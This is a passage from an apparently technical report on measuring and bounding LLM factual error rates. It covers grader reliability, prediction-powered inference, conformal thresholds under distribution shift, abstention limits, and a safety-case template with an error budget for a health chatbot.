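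They also had an AI reviewer re-examine every answer that the strict labeller had rejected. It found the model at fault in only 35% of them. Correcting those labels alone made the original threshold look too cautious for all four models, the reverse of what the experts found for the two models they judged. Auditing rejected answers can only lower the measured error rate, so an audit of a labeller has to cover accepted answers as well. The AI reviewer's consistency also did not show that it was accurate. In the first part of this audit, two independent passes agreed in 92.9% of cases on whether the model was at fault. But human experts who checked its verdicts on which reference queries were defective agreed with it on only 63.7% of the questions it had examined.

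The choice of labeller also affected how confidence scores compared. In all 16 combinations of score and model, scores based on agreement between queries looked better when judged by the labeller whose databases had been used to group the queries. For XiYan-32B, building the score on the additional databases made it 8.3 points better at separating right from wrong answers when the strict labeller judged them, but only 1.5 points better when the experts did, a gain that could be chance. A chatbot developer who uses one language model both to score claims and to label them can expect a similar bias.

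The experts judged only two models, both derived from Qwen, on one benchmark. Correctness is easier to check in text-to-SQL than in chat because a program can run the query and compare the result with a reference.

### Error rates measured on production prompts

Checking 600 chat answers by hand takes about 225 hours, at seven or eight claims per answer and three minutes per claim. AI companies therefore use language models as graders.

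OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an early large-scale example. The company took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, had its models answer with web browsing enabled, and used a grading model with web access to find major and minor factual errors. OpenAI charted these results:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
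| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Conformal factuality would bound the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, including minor errors, which the 4.8% leaves out. GPT-5 (thinking) made an average of about 0.34 wrong claims per answer, so that share could be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%. If errors were independent across claims, it would be about 29%.

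Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims it had extracted. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly spot errors that the reviewers had missed. That is plausible, and the agreement rate is similar to what Chen and colleagues found between GPT-5-nano and graduate students. But 25% disagreement is a lot when the error rate is 4.5%, even if the checked claims were not representative. The check also could not reveal errors in claims that the grader failed to extract.

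Later figures are hard to compare with these. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 lists 0.8% of claims as wrong and 5.8% of answers as containing a major error. For GPT-5 (thinking), the same card lists 1.1% of claims as wrong, down from 4.5% in the original card, and major errors in 7.3% of answers, up from 4.8%. The model is nominally the same, so the prompts, the grader, the model version or the definitions probably changed.

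Definitions alone can make a large difference to error rates. The 5.8% rate of major errors is more than 20 times GPT-5.2's real rate of "fabricated facts" in the deployment-simulation study, probably in large part because "fabricated facts" is a narrower category that leaves out honest mistakes.

OpenAI's most recent tests use deliberately difficult prompts. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The September card for GPT-6 Astra covers only user-flagged conversations, and OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns in both cards that the rates don't represent production use. These results are good evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes, but a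 calibrated bound needs the absolute error rate on ordinary prompts.

Outsiders also find the methods hard to assess. Fortune (2026) reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

### Users as labellers

Users know what they meant and whether an edit did what they wanted, so their reactions might be an easy source of labels. Quach and colleagues recommend real users as labellers, but they mean users who assess each sampled answer, not users who press a feedback button only when they choose to.

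Few users volunteer a rating, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose 10% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. The service receives 50 deserved complaints and 90 undeserved ones. Users have then complained about 1.4% of answers, and 36% of those answers are wrong. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10%. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, so they are least likely to report a convincing falsehood.

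Follow-up messages provide more data but are just as hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied them in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two public chat logs. They found that praise was rare and that criticism was common later in conversations. Their definition of negative feedback includes rephrasing a request and asking for more detail, so "Could you label the y-axis?" counts against an answer even if the answer contains no false claims.

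Praise can be misleading as well. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and the researchers read examples and found that users often praised a model for complying with an inappropriate request. Automatic detection of feedback was also weak. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every later user message in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

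Feedback is more useful for deciding which conversations to label. The health service could treat conversations with complaints as a separate stratum, label more of them, and weight them by their share of traffic. It would still have to sample conversations without complaints, which would contain most of the errors in the example above.

### Combining human and automated labels

The service can afford a few hundred careful human labels and many thousands of automated ones. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The automated grader labels all $N$ answers, and people label a random sample of $n$ of them. Let $f$ be 1 if the grader calls an answer wrong and $y$ be 1 if a person does. The estimated error rate is

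$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the error rate across all answers, as judged by the grader, and the second corrects it by the grader's average mistake on the human-labelled sample.

Suppose the grader rejects 6% of 20,000 filtered answers. Among 600 that people also label, the grader misses 12 wrong answers and rejects 6 right ones. Its rejection rate is therefore too low by 6 in 600, or 1 percentage point, and the corrected error rate is 7%. The standard error is about 0.73 points, compared with 1.04 for the 600 human labels alone. Human labels alone would reach the same precision with about 1,240 answers.

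The gain depends on how often the grader and the reviewers disagree, which was 3% of the time in this example. If they disagreed on 25% of answers, about equally often in each direction, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the service would do better to ignore the grader. A later version of the method multiplies the grader's labels by a weight estimated from the data, so a poor grader has little influence.

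To choose a threshold, the service can repeat the calculation for each candidate and accept only those whose upper confidence limit is below the promised error rate. In the example, the one-sided 95% limit is about 8.2%, so that threshold would support a promised error rate of 10% but not 8%. These limits rely on a large-sample approximation instead of the exact ranking argument behind conformal prediction, and trying many thresholds requires the usual correction for multiple tests.

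The human-labelled answers have to be a random sample of the ones the grader labelled. If reviewers see only answers the grader labelled with low confidence, the correction will miss the grader's confident mistakes. Leaving out prompts that reviewers aren't allowed to read can also bias the correction. The method also treats the human labels as the truth. If reviewers believe a medical myth and both they and the grader mark answers that repeat it as correct, $y_j - f_j$ is zero for those answers, and the correction leaves the error in place.

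## Correcting the threshold when traffic differs from the calibration set

Labels are expensive, so a developer whose traffic no longer resembles the calibration set will want to keep using the labels it already has. The developer can change how much each old case counts, set separate thresholds for different groups of prompts, or decline prompts that look unfamiliar. The developer can also collect new labels while the system runs and adjust the threshold as those labels arrive. Each correction relies on a different assumption about what has stayed the same between the calibration set and current traffic.

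### Reweighting the old cases

In the earlier example of a changed mix, common questions made up 80% of the calibration set but only 50% of traffic, and obscure questions made up the rest. To correct for this, each common question in the calibration set should count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each obscure question 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. These weights are called likelihood ratios and are calculated the same way as weights for a stratified sample.

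Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed using such ratios in conformal prediction in 2019, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* builds on their method. Let $w_i$ be the ratio for calibration prompt $i$, $r_i$ the lowest safe cut-off for its answer, and $w_{\text{new}}$ the ratio for the new prompt. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, r_i \le t} w_i}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

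If every ratio is 1, this is the usual rule. The new prompt's cut-off is unknown, so the method treats it as higher than any threshold, which is why the prompt's weight appears only in the denominator.

The developer has to estimate the weights, unlike in deliberate over-sampling, where they are known exactly. The usual method is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from traffic. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from traffic, that prompt's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method requires a sample of users' prompts, but the answers to them don't need to be labeled.

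The method assumes that a given prompt produces the same errors in the calibration set and in traffic, and that only the mix of prompts differs. A new model version, different standing instructions or a stricter labeller would violate this assumption, and the weights can't correct for any of them.

With 40 common and 10 obscure prompts, the weights above give the obscure prompts half of the total weight and reduce the effective sample size from 50 to 32.

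### Prompts unlike anything in the set

Reweighting only changes how much each labelled case counts, so it cannot show how often the model gets a type of question wrong if the calibration set has no examples of that type. For instance, if users ask about drug interactions and the calibration set contains no such questions, its labels would be the same whether the model gets 5% or 50% of those questions wrong.

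When a prompt is much more common in real traffic than in the calibration set, the guarantee may hold only because the filter deletes the whole answer. Suppose 100 calibration prompts have weights that add up to 100, and the error limit is 10%. If a new prompt has a ratio above about 11, its weight is more than 10% of the total, including its own, so no threshold can reach 90% and the filter has to delete everything. The same happens with any kind of prompt that never occurs in the calibration set, because its ratio is infinite.

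This is probably the usual case with curated question sets. A classifier could separate Mohri and Hashimoto's biography requests, used here as calibration prompts, from nearly all user messages, so it would give the biography requests ratios close to zero and the user messages very large ones.

### Comparing meanings and capping the weight

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction* makes two changes to avoid this. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and trains the classifier on these embeddings. It also replaces $w_{\text{new}}$ with the largest weight of any calibration prompt, so an unusual new prompt can no longer make the threshold infinite.

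The algorithm weights each calibration prompt by how typical it is of a whole batch of traffic, and it applies the same threshold to every prompt in the batch. The paper instead describes the weights as measuring how close each calibration prompt is to the new prompt.

In the example with 50 prompts, the largest weight is 2.5, which is 4.8% of the new total of 52.5. This share is a reserve against the unknown cut-off, and it uses almost half of a 10% error limit. In general, the reserve is between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. If $n_{\text{eff}}$ is below 81, the reserve can exceed 10%, and the filter may again have to delete everything.

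The cap makes the method usable, but coverage can fall below the target. The paper bounds the loss of coverage with total variation distances between scores, which a developer can't measure without labelled traffic. The loss is small if prompts with similar embeddings lead to similar scores. That assumption is plausible for many subjects, but "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" have similar wording, and a model could be much less reliable on one than on the other.

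The researchers used MMLU exam questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. They did this for 16 open models, with a coverage target of 90%. Under the standard method, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it was below 90% on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, while making the lists of answer options only modestly longer.

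These results show that weights can correct for a change of subject. But all the questions were multiple choice and came from one collection, so the calibration and test prompts differed far less than trivia questions and chat messages do. According to the paper, open-ended answers would need new scores and new ways of testing.

Labeling new examples can help more than reweighting the calibration set. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, calibrated an abstention threshold on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, with a limit of 10% errors among answered questions. They then applied it to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

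| Labels used to set the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B | Share of science questions answered |
|---|---|
| Exam questions only | 29% |
| Exam questions, reweighted | 38% |
| 50 science questions | 28% |
| 100 science questions | 56% |
| 500 science questions | 70% |

With two other models, the threshold set on the exam questions was so strict that the system answered nothing. These answer rates measure how useful each threshold was, but not whether it kept errors under the limit. Still, a team that can label 100 answers from its own traffic should probably do that before building a system to estimate weights.

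### A separate threshold for each group

Reweighting requires an estimate of the new mix. If the error rate is at most 10% within every group of prompts, the mix no longer matters, because the overall rate is an average of the group rates:

$$\sum_k q_k e_k \le \alpha \quad \text{if every } e_k \le \alpha,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of traffic in group $k$ and $e_k$ the error rate there. The health service could set a threshold for questions about medicines and another for questions about symptoms, and the bound would survive a winter in which medicines become twice as common. It needs no data on the new traffic at all, provided that each group's questions stay as difficult as before and that no new kind of question appears.

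At the extreme, every prompt would be its own group, and the service would promise that for each prompt, the filtered answer is free of false claims at least 90% of the time. To keep this promise, it would have to know how reliable the model is on that exact prompt, but a typical user's prompt doesn't appear in the calibration set. The labels are then equally compatible with a model that is always right about the prompt and one that is always confidently wrong. A method that makes no assumptions has to allow for the second possibility, so it would have to return an empty answer at least 90% of the time. Exact validity for every prompt therefore requires an assumption that links prompts to each other, for instance that the model's errors change gradually from one prompt to similar ones.

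*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) offers a compromise for conformal factuality. The developer chooses a limited list of groups, and the method guarantees the target error rate in each. The groups may overlap, so a question about pregnancy medication can belong to both "pregnancy" and "medicines".

Because a prompt can belong to several groups, the method fits one formula for the threshold instead of sorting each group's cut-offs separately. The formula adds up a number for each group that the prompt belongs to. With a 10% error limit, a calibration case whose lowest safe cut-off is $d$ above the fitted threshold adds a penalty of $0.9d$, and one whose cut-off is $d$ below adds $0.1d$. The total penalty is smallest when about 10% of the cases in each group lie above the threshold. The new prompt's cut-off is unknown,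 so the method tries possible values, refits the formula with each one, and uses the largest value that doesn't exceed the resulting threshold for that prompt.

Cherian and colleagues tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for people with Wikipedia pages. They split the people into five groups by how often readers viewed their page in January 2023, from under 100 times to over a million. With a single threshold, the share of answers that exceeded the limit of three false claims varied between the groups, but with the group method it was close to the target in all five. The filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones, for whom the model is less reliable.

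A strict threshold for a difficult group may leave very little text, so Cherian and colleagues let the guaranteed probability that the remaining text is free of errors vary with the prompt. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a filter calibrated for 90% removed almost the whole answer, but lowering the level to 63% kept nearly all of it. On several thousand medical questions, the guaranteed probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% when the method aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims, and they matched the observed rates. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the claims by comparing them with reference answers, some of which were also written by language models. A health service would also have to decide whether to show people medical advice that has a 63% chance of being free of errors.

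### When the share of hard questions rises

Salem and colleagues measured how badly a single abstention threshold can fail when the mix of question groups changes. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix of 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. They repeated this for 500 random splits and counted a split as a breach if more than 10% of the answered test questions were wrong.

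| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed mix** | | | |
| Breaches with one threshold | 47% | 32% | 15% |
| Breaches with one threshold per difficulty | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| **Unchanged mix** | | | |
| Answer rate with one threshold | 85% | 70% | 29% |
| Answer rate with the hierarchical method | 48% | 48% | 8% |

The 47% is the share of trials in which the error rate went over the limit. The average error rate in those trials was 9.9%, so most probably went over by a few percentage points. The single threshold also went over the limit in 9–11% of trials when the mix had not changed, although the method should keep this to at most 5%. Some of this excess is noise in the test half. Another likely cause is that the procedure tests 100 candidate thresholds and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests.

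The experiment also has a circularity, because Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the same uncertainty score that the threshold uses. When they repeated the experiment with difficulty defined by a different model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31–39% of trials.

Their hierarchical method arranges the groups as a tree, with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within each subject. Each group gets its own threshold. A new question starts in its most specific group and moves up a level if its uncertainty is too high for that group's threshold, or if the group had too few labels to set one. The method calibrates the larger groups only on questions left unanswered in the smaller ones, because those are the questions that will reach them in use. It also splits the 5% chance of failure equally between all groups, so that the guarantee holds for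 all of them at once.

With the unchanged mix, the hierarchical method had no breaches for Qwen or Llama, and breaches in 3% of trials for Gemma. But it lowered the answer rate by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama.

Salem and colleagues then tested whether the tree itself caused the improvement. They set a single threshold so that the model answered the same share of questions as it did with the hierarchical method, and this protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore came from answering fewer questions. The tree is still useful because it finds a safe answer rate automatically, whereas the single threshold had to be set to match the tree's rate.

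The number of labels limits how finely a service can divide its traffic. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is at most 10%, the service needs at least 29 labeled answers with no errors. If the health service had 20 topics with three levels of difficulty each, the tree would have 81 groups, made up of the 60 smallest groups, the 20 topics and the traffic as a whole. Splitting the 5% chance of error evenly between them raises the minimum to 71 error-free answers per group, or 4,260 for the 60 smallest groups.

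Group thresholds also can't correct for a change in how the model answers. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen with an ordinary prompt template, then tested it on the same questions with a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among answered questions rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new template lowered it to 6.7%, but the answer rate dropped from 67% to 36%. Switching to a more formal template instead kept the error rate within the limit, at 7.8%. Developers can't easily tell in advance which template edits are harmless, so they need at least a small batch of new labels after any change to the standing instructions.

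### Declining prompts that look unfamiliar

If the old labels say nothing about a new kind of prompt, the system could simply decline to answer it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this with a statistical test. They sample several answers to each calibration prompt and calculate the entropy, a measure of how much the answers differ. Let $u_i$ be this uncertainty for calibration prompt $i$ and $u_{\text{new}}$ the uncertainty for the new one. With $N$ calibration prompts, the p-value is

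$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : u_i \ge u_{\text{new}}\}}{N+1}.$$

Suppose there are 199 calibration prompts and only three are at least as uncertain as the new one. Then $p = 4/200 = 0.02$, and a system that tests at the 5% level declines to answer. A stricter version counts only the calibration prompts for which the method's output contained the right answer. Wang and colleagues report that the tests controlled error rates whether the calibration and test questions came from the same subject or different ones.

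The test needs no traffic beyond the new prompt, but it declines up to 5% of prompts even when traffic has not changed. The prompts it accepts are no longer typical of all traffic, so the calibration set should go through the same test.

The test rejects only prompts with unusually high uncertainty. If the model repeats the same misconception every time, its entropy is as low as possible, $p$ equals 1, and the prompt passes. The test therefore misses the confident errors that do the most damage to a calibrated bound. A filter or abstention threshold would have caught many of the unfamiliar prompts it does reject.

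It also misses a change in the mix of familiar prompts, such as the one that raised the error rate from 10% to 19%. The service would have to detect such a change from its monthly topic counts.

Wang and colleagues also point out that some earlier methods drop calibration prompts if none of the model's sampled answers is right. This makes the calibration set easier than the traffic, since users will still send such prompts. If the model never produces a right answer to 30 of 199 calibration prompts, a method that picks from its sampled answers can't guarantee an error rate below 30/200 = 15%, and removing those 30 prompts would only hide this limit.

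### Adjusting the threshold during use

The corrections so far all rely on old labels. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a different approach in 2021, adaptive conformal inference, which uses feedback from live traffic. In a simple version for a filter, the threshold $t$ moves after each labelled answer:

$$t_{\text{next}} = t + \gamma\,(\text{error} - \alpha),$$

where "error" is 1 if a false claim got through and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, an error raises the threshold by 0.009 and a correct answer lowers it by 0.001. The two movements balance when one answer in ten contains an error.

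The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After $T$ labelled answers, the threshold has moved from $t_0$ to $t_T$, so

$$\text{average error rate} = \alpha + \frac{t_T - t_0}{\gamma T}.$$

If the threshold stays between 0 and 1, the average can exceed the target by at most $1/(\gamma T)$. A filter that deletes everything makes no errors, so the threshold can't rise much above 1. This argument requires no assumptions about the prompts, which can come from anywhere and change at any time.

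However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the average error rate could exceed the target by up to 1 percentage point after 10,000 labelled answers. A health service that labels 50 answers a week has only 600 after 12 weeks, when the excess could still be almost 17 points. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 reduces this to 1.7 points, but each error then raises the threshold by 0.09, and the filter would swing between lenient and very strict. The average can also hide bad periods. If a system had errors in 20% of its answers in January and none in February because it deleted everything, its average over two equally busy months would be 10%.

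If declined prompts count as correct, the rule controls only the average error rate over all prompts, and the error rate among the prompts the system answers can be much higher.

### How many prompts a system has to decline

No adjustment can make up for a model that is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share of prompts that any system has to decline to keep errors among its answers at or below $\alpha$. Let $\mu$ be the base error rate, meaning the rate if the system answered everything, and let $p$ be the share of prompts it answers. Wrong answers can make up at most $\alpha p$ of all prompts. In the best case, every declined prompt is one the model would have got wrong, which accounts for another $1-p$. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, and therefore

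$$1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

With a base error rate of 25% and a target of 10%, the system has to decline at least 0.15/0.9, or 16.7%, of prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the model would get 250 wrong. If the system declines 167 of those and nothing else, 83 of its 833 answers are wrong, which is just under 10%. A real uncertainty score also rejects some right answers, so the actual share has to be higher, up to 100% if the score is pure noise.

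This formula uses the base error rate in traffic. A developer whose calibration set has a base error rate of 12% would expect a minimum error rate of only 2.2% among the answers given. Suppose the system then goes live and declines 5% of prompts, and a labelled sample shows that the model would get 25% of traffic wrong. Even if the model would have got every declined prompt wrong, 20 of every 95 answers are wrong, an error rate of 21%. The developer can work this out without examining the uncertainty score or the threshold.

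The base rate is an estimate. For a sample of 1,000 labelled answers, Kotte's formula subtracts 4.3 percentage points to account for the uncertainty. If the measured rate is 25%, the developer can be confident only that the system has to decline at least 12.4%.

### A monitor that waits for evidence

Kotte also tested thresholds on new datasets without recalibrating them. One task was finding names in text, with thresholds set on news articles and applied to social media posts or Wikipedia. The other was answering questions, with thresholds set on trivia and applied to Google queries. The tests covered 16 combinations of model and dataset change, all with a target of 10%.

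| | Missed the target | What happened in the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 | It gave almost no answers |
| Adaptive threshold | 14 of 16 | It gave almost no answers |
| Monitor | 0 of 16 | It gave almost no answers in any of the 16 |

The base error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so any valid system had to decline at least a third of the inputs, and in the hardest case more than four-fifths. The monitor had a perfect record because it declined essentially every input. That was safer than the other two, but it doesn't show that the monitor can keep a system useful after a change.

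Kotte's result for the adaptive threshold is weak evidence against adaptive methods because the printed rule has the wrong sign. After an error, it lowers the confidence required to answer, so the system answers more. The results fit this mistake, since in eight of the 16 cases the adaptive system still answered about 90% or more of the inputs while its average error was between 43% and 73%. The wrong sign also makes it hard to interpret Kotte's finding that, under gradual change, the adaptive threshold missed the target in 1 of 25 cases and the fixed one in 15.

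For each candidate threshold, the monitor keeps a running upper confidence limit on the average error rate of all answers that would pass it. The limit stays valid however often someone checks it. The system answers only when a prompt passes a threshold whose limit is below the target. With Kotte's settings, a single candidate threshold and a 10% target, the limit drops below the target only after more than 200 labelled answers without any errors, and several candidates require more.

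The monitor did release answers on tasks where the model was accurate enough. With a 10% target, it released 65% of one model's outputs on a data-extraction task, and none contained an error. With a looser 40% target, it released 97% of the same model's outputs on finding names in news articles, with an average error of 26%.

These results depend on full feedback, meaning someone also labels the answers the system decided not to give. Without those labels, the monitor could test a threshold only by showing users answers that might be wrong. Kotte proves that a method without full feedback can't guarantee that the error rate stays within the limit at every moment under arbitrary change, unless it never answers. In the proof, an adversary waits for the system's first answer and makes it wrong, so the error rate is immediately 100%. The monitor would also fail against this adversary, because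 its confidence limit covers the average over all prompts that pass a threshold, including earlier ones it declined. It therefore can't rule out a sudden run of errors in the answers users see.

Full feedback is still worth having. The health service could take a random sample of all prompts, including those it declines, generate answers without showing them to users, and have people label the answers. The service would then learn whether it could safely answer more prompts, and it could get the base error rate from the same sample.

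| Correction | Data it needs from current traffic | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated likelihood ratios | Unlabelled prompts | The model's errors on any given prompt, and every kind of prompt has to appear in the calibration set |
| Domain-shift-aware weights | Unlabelled prompts | The model's errors on prompts with similar embeddings |
| Group or hierarchical thresholds | Neither, if the groups cover all traffic | The model's errors within each group |
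| Declining unfamiliar prompts (SConU) | Neither, apart from the new prompt itself | The reliability of answers about which the model is confident |
| Adaptive threshold | Labelled answers, continuously | Nothing, but the guarantee covers only the long-run average |
| Monitor | Labelled answers, including to declined prompts | Nothing for the average so far, but the next answers have to resemble the earlier ones |

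## Writing the representativeness claim and checking it

Other people can rely on the health service's error rate only if the service writes down what the rate covers and what would prove it wrong. Engineers put such claims in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Where the bound fits in a safety case

Several British industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to advanced AI. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes it must not cause, and justifies its assumptions about the deployment. It then argues that the parts of the system are unlikely to cause those outcomes, either individually or together. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, but the same structure works for an assistant that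 might give wrong advice about cough syrup.

A calibrated bound fits best into what they call a trustworthiness argument, in which the developer accepts that a system could do harm but argues that it reliably behaves as intended. The developer first has to show through tests that the system has some safety property, and then that it will keep this property for the whole deployment window, the period that the safety case covers. One of their example properties is truthfulness on a specific distribution of questions. The bound is evidence for the first step, provided the calibration prompts come from that distribution. For the second step, the developer needs a reason to expect that later prompts will resemble the earlier ones.

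Parts of OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 rest on sampled traffic, though the card isn't a full safety case. OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.5 with the new model and forecast that roughly 9 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. It states in the card that it sampled uniformly and excluded multi-modal conversations and users who don't share their data. It also warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 itself, the simulated rates of disallowed content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

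### A template for the claim

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine a safety case. The table is a template filled in for the health service, with separate evidence and a separate defeater for each part of the claim.

| Part | The health service's entry | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
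| Population | Prompts, with their context, that version 3 of the gate admits, including attacks | The gate's code and its counts of admitted and refused prompts | Some prompts reach the model without passing the gate |
| Period | Prompts from 1 September to 30 November 2026, for a claim that runs to 28 February 2027 | Timestamps and weekly topic counts | Winter brings a kind of question that the autumn log lacks |
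| Frame and exclusions | Users who agreed to quality checks, who send 88% of prompts | A count for every exclusion | Chats donated by people who had refused show over twice the error rate |
| Sampling method | 600 turns, drawn uniformly at random | The drawing program and its random seed | Somebody swapped out garbled or unanswerable prompts |
| Labeller | An automated grader with written rules, which misses 15% of wrong answers | Pharmacists' blind labels on answers it accepted and answers it rejected | The grader misses many more of the errors that survive the filter |
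| Model version and settings | One fixed model, with its standing instructions, scorer and filter | Configuration records, and a comparison of replayed with live answers | The provider serves a different model under the same name |
| Bound | The error rate, with the share of answers that the filter emptied | A test sample that played no part in choosing the threshold | Someone adjusted the threshold after seeing the test results |
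| Expiry conditions | 28 February, or earlier if the model changes, a new user group arrives or a topic's share moves by 10 points | Automatic alerts, and a named person who can withdraw the claim | An alert went off and the service kept using the claim |

The error rate in the claim is different from confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's record, and would still do so if the forecast were a probability. Similarly, the service could be 90% sure that at most 11% of its answers contain a false claim.

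It is hard to be confident in a claim with many parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. If the health service were 95% sure of each of its eight parts, and the doubts were independent, it would be only 66% sure that all eight held. The calculation assumes that the claim fails if any part fails, and Barrett and colleagues note that other structures might give higher confidence, such as several separate arguments for the same point.

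They also describe a trade-off in which a developer weakens a claim to be more confident in it. The service can do this by adding its known sources of error to the rate it publishes.

### An error budget

Suppose the service fixes its threshold and then draws a fresh random sample of 600 filtered answers. The grader finds a false claim in 30 of them.

| Step | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
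| Measured by the grader | 30/600 | 5.0% |
| Corrected for the 15% of wrong answers that the grader misses | 5.0%/0.85 | 5.9% |
| Allowing the unseen 12% of traffic twice that rate | 0.88 × 5.9% + 0.12 × 11.8% | 6.6% |
| Adding 2 points for drift | 6.6% + 2% | 8.6% |

The correction for the grader is measured, while the other two are judgements that the service has to defend. Without the assumed factor of two for unseen users, the service would have to allow for every unseen answer being wrong, and the total would be 0.88 × 5.9% + 12% + 2%, or about 19%. More than half of that comes from people whose prompts the service never saw, so asking some of them to donate chats could improve the claim more than labelling another thousand visible answers.

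If a topic gains 10 percentage points of share from another topic whose error rate is 20 points lower, the overall error rate rises by two points, which the two points allowed for drift would cover. The template's 10-point expiry condition is based on this calculation. If a topic's share moves further than that, the budget may no longer cover the change.

The budget treats the 5% as exact, but it comes from only 600 answers. The one-sided 95% upper limit for 30 errors in 600 is about 6.7%, and the same steps then give a total of nearly 11%. A service that had promised "at most 10%" couldn't defend the promise with this sample, even though 8.6% is below 10%. An automated grader makes it easy to grade more answers, and if the error rate were still 5% on 2,000 answers, the total would fall to just under 10%.

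The grader's miss rate is also uncertain. If the 15% came from 40 wrong answers, six of which the grader missed, the true rate could plausibly be 25%. The 5.9% would then be 6.7%, and adding more automated labels would not reveal the difference.

### Rewriting "the system is 95% factual"

A press officer who sees the measured 5% might write that the system is 95% factual. That wording leaves unclear whether the 95% refers to claims or answers, and it implies that the rate holds for everyone, indefinitely. Even with real figures, "95% factual" can be ambiguous. For GPT-5 (thinking), it would roughly fit two of the figures in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*: the share of claims that were correct and the share of answers without a major error.

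The service could publish this instead:

> In autumn 2026, an automated grader checked 600 randomly chosen answers, after filtering, to people who had agreed to quality checks. It found no false claim in 95% of them. The grader misses some errors, we could not check everyone's questions, and questions change over time. Allowing for this, we estimate that up to 9% of answers contain a false claim, or up to 11% if the sample was unlucky. This estimate applies until 28 February 2027 and does not measure how often answers are dangerous.

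This is longer and less flattering, but a reader can tell whether it applies to them, and a reviewer can test it.

### How a reviewer would check it

The reviewer should first ask for the sampling frame with a count at every step. At 3,000 admitted prompts a day, the 91 days from September to November produce 273,000 prompts. If 12% came from people who had refused quality checks, removing those prompts should leave about 240,000. If the service's file contains only 190,000, an exclusion missing from the claim has removed about 50,000 more, perhaps a filter that drops long messages to save money.

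Next, the reviewer chooses a seed, draws a new random sample from that frame, and has independent experts label the answers. The reviewer should compare the resulting error rate with the 5.9% in the budget, because the expert labels include errors that the grader misses, but the sample still leaves out the unseen users. With 300 answers, 26 or more errors would occur about 3% of the time if the true rate were 5.9%, and about 80% of the time if it were 10%. If the prompts are too sensitive to leave the service's systems, the experts can work inside those systems.

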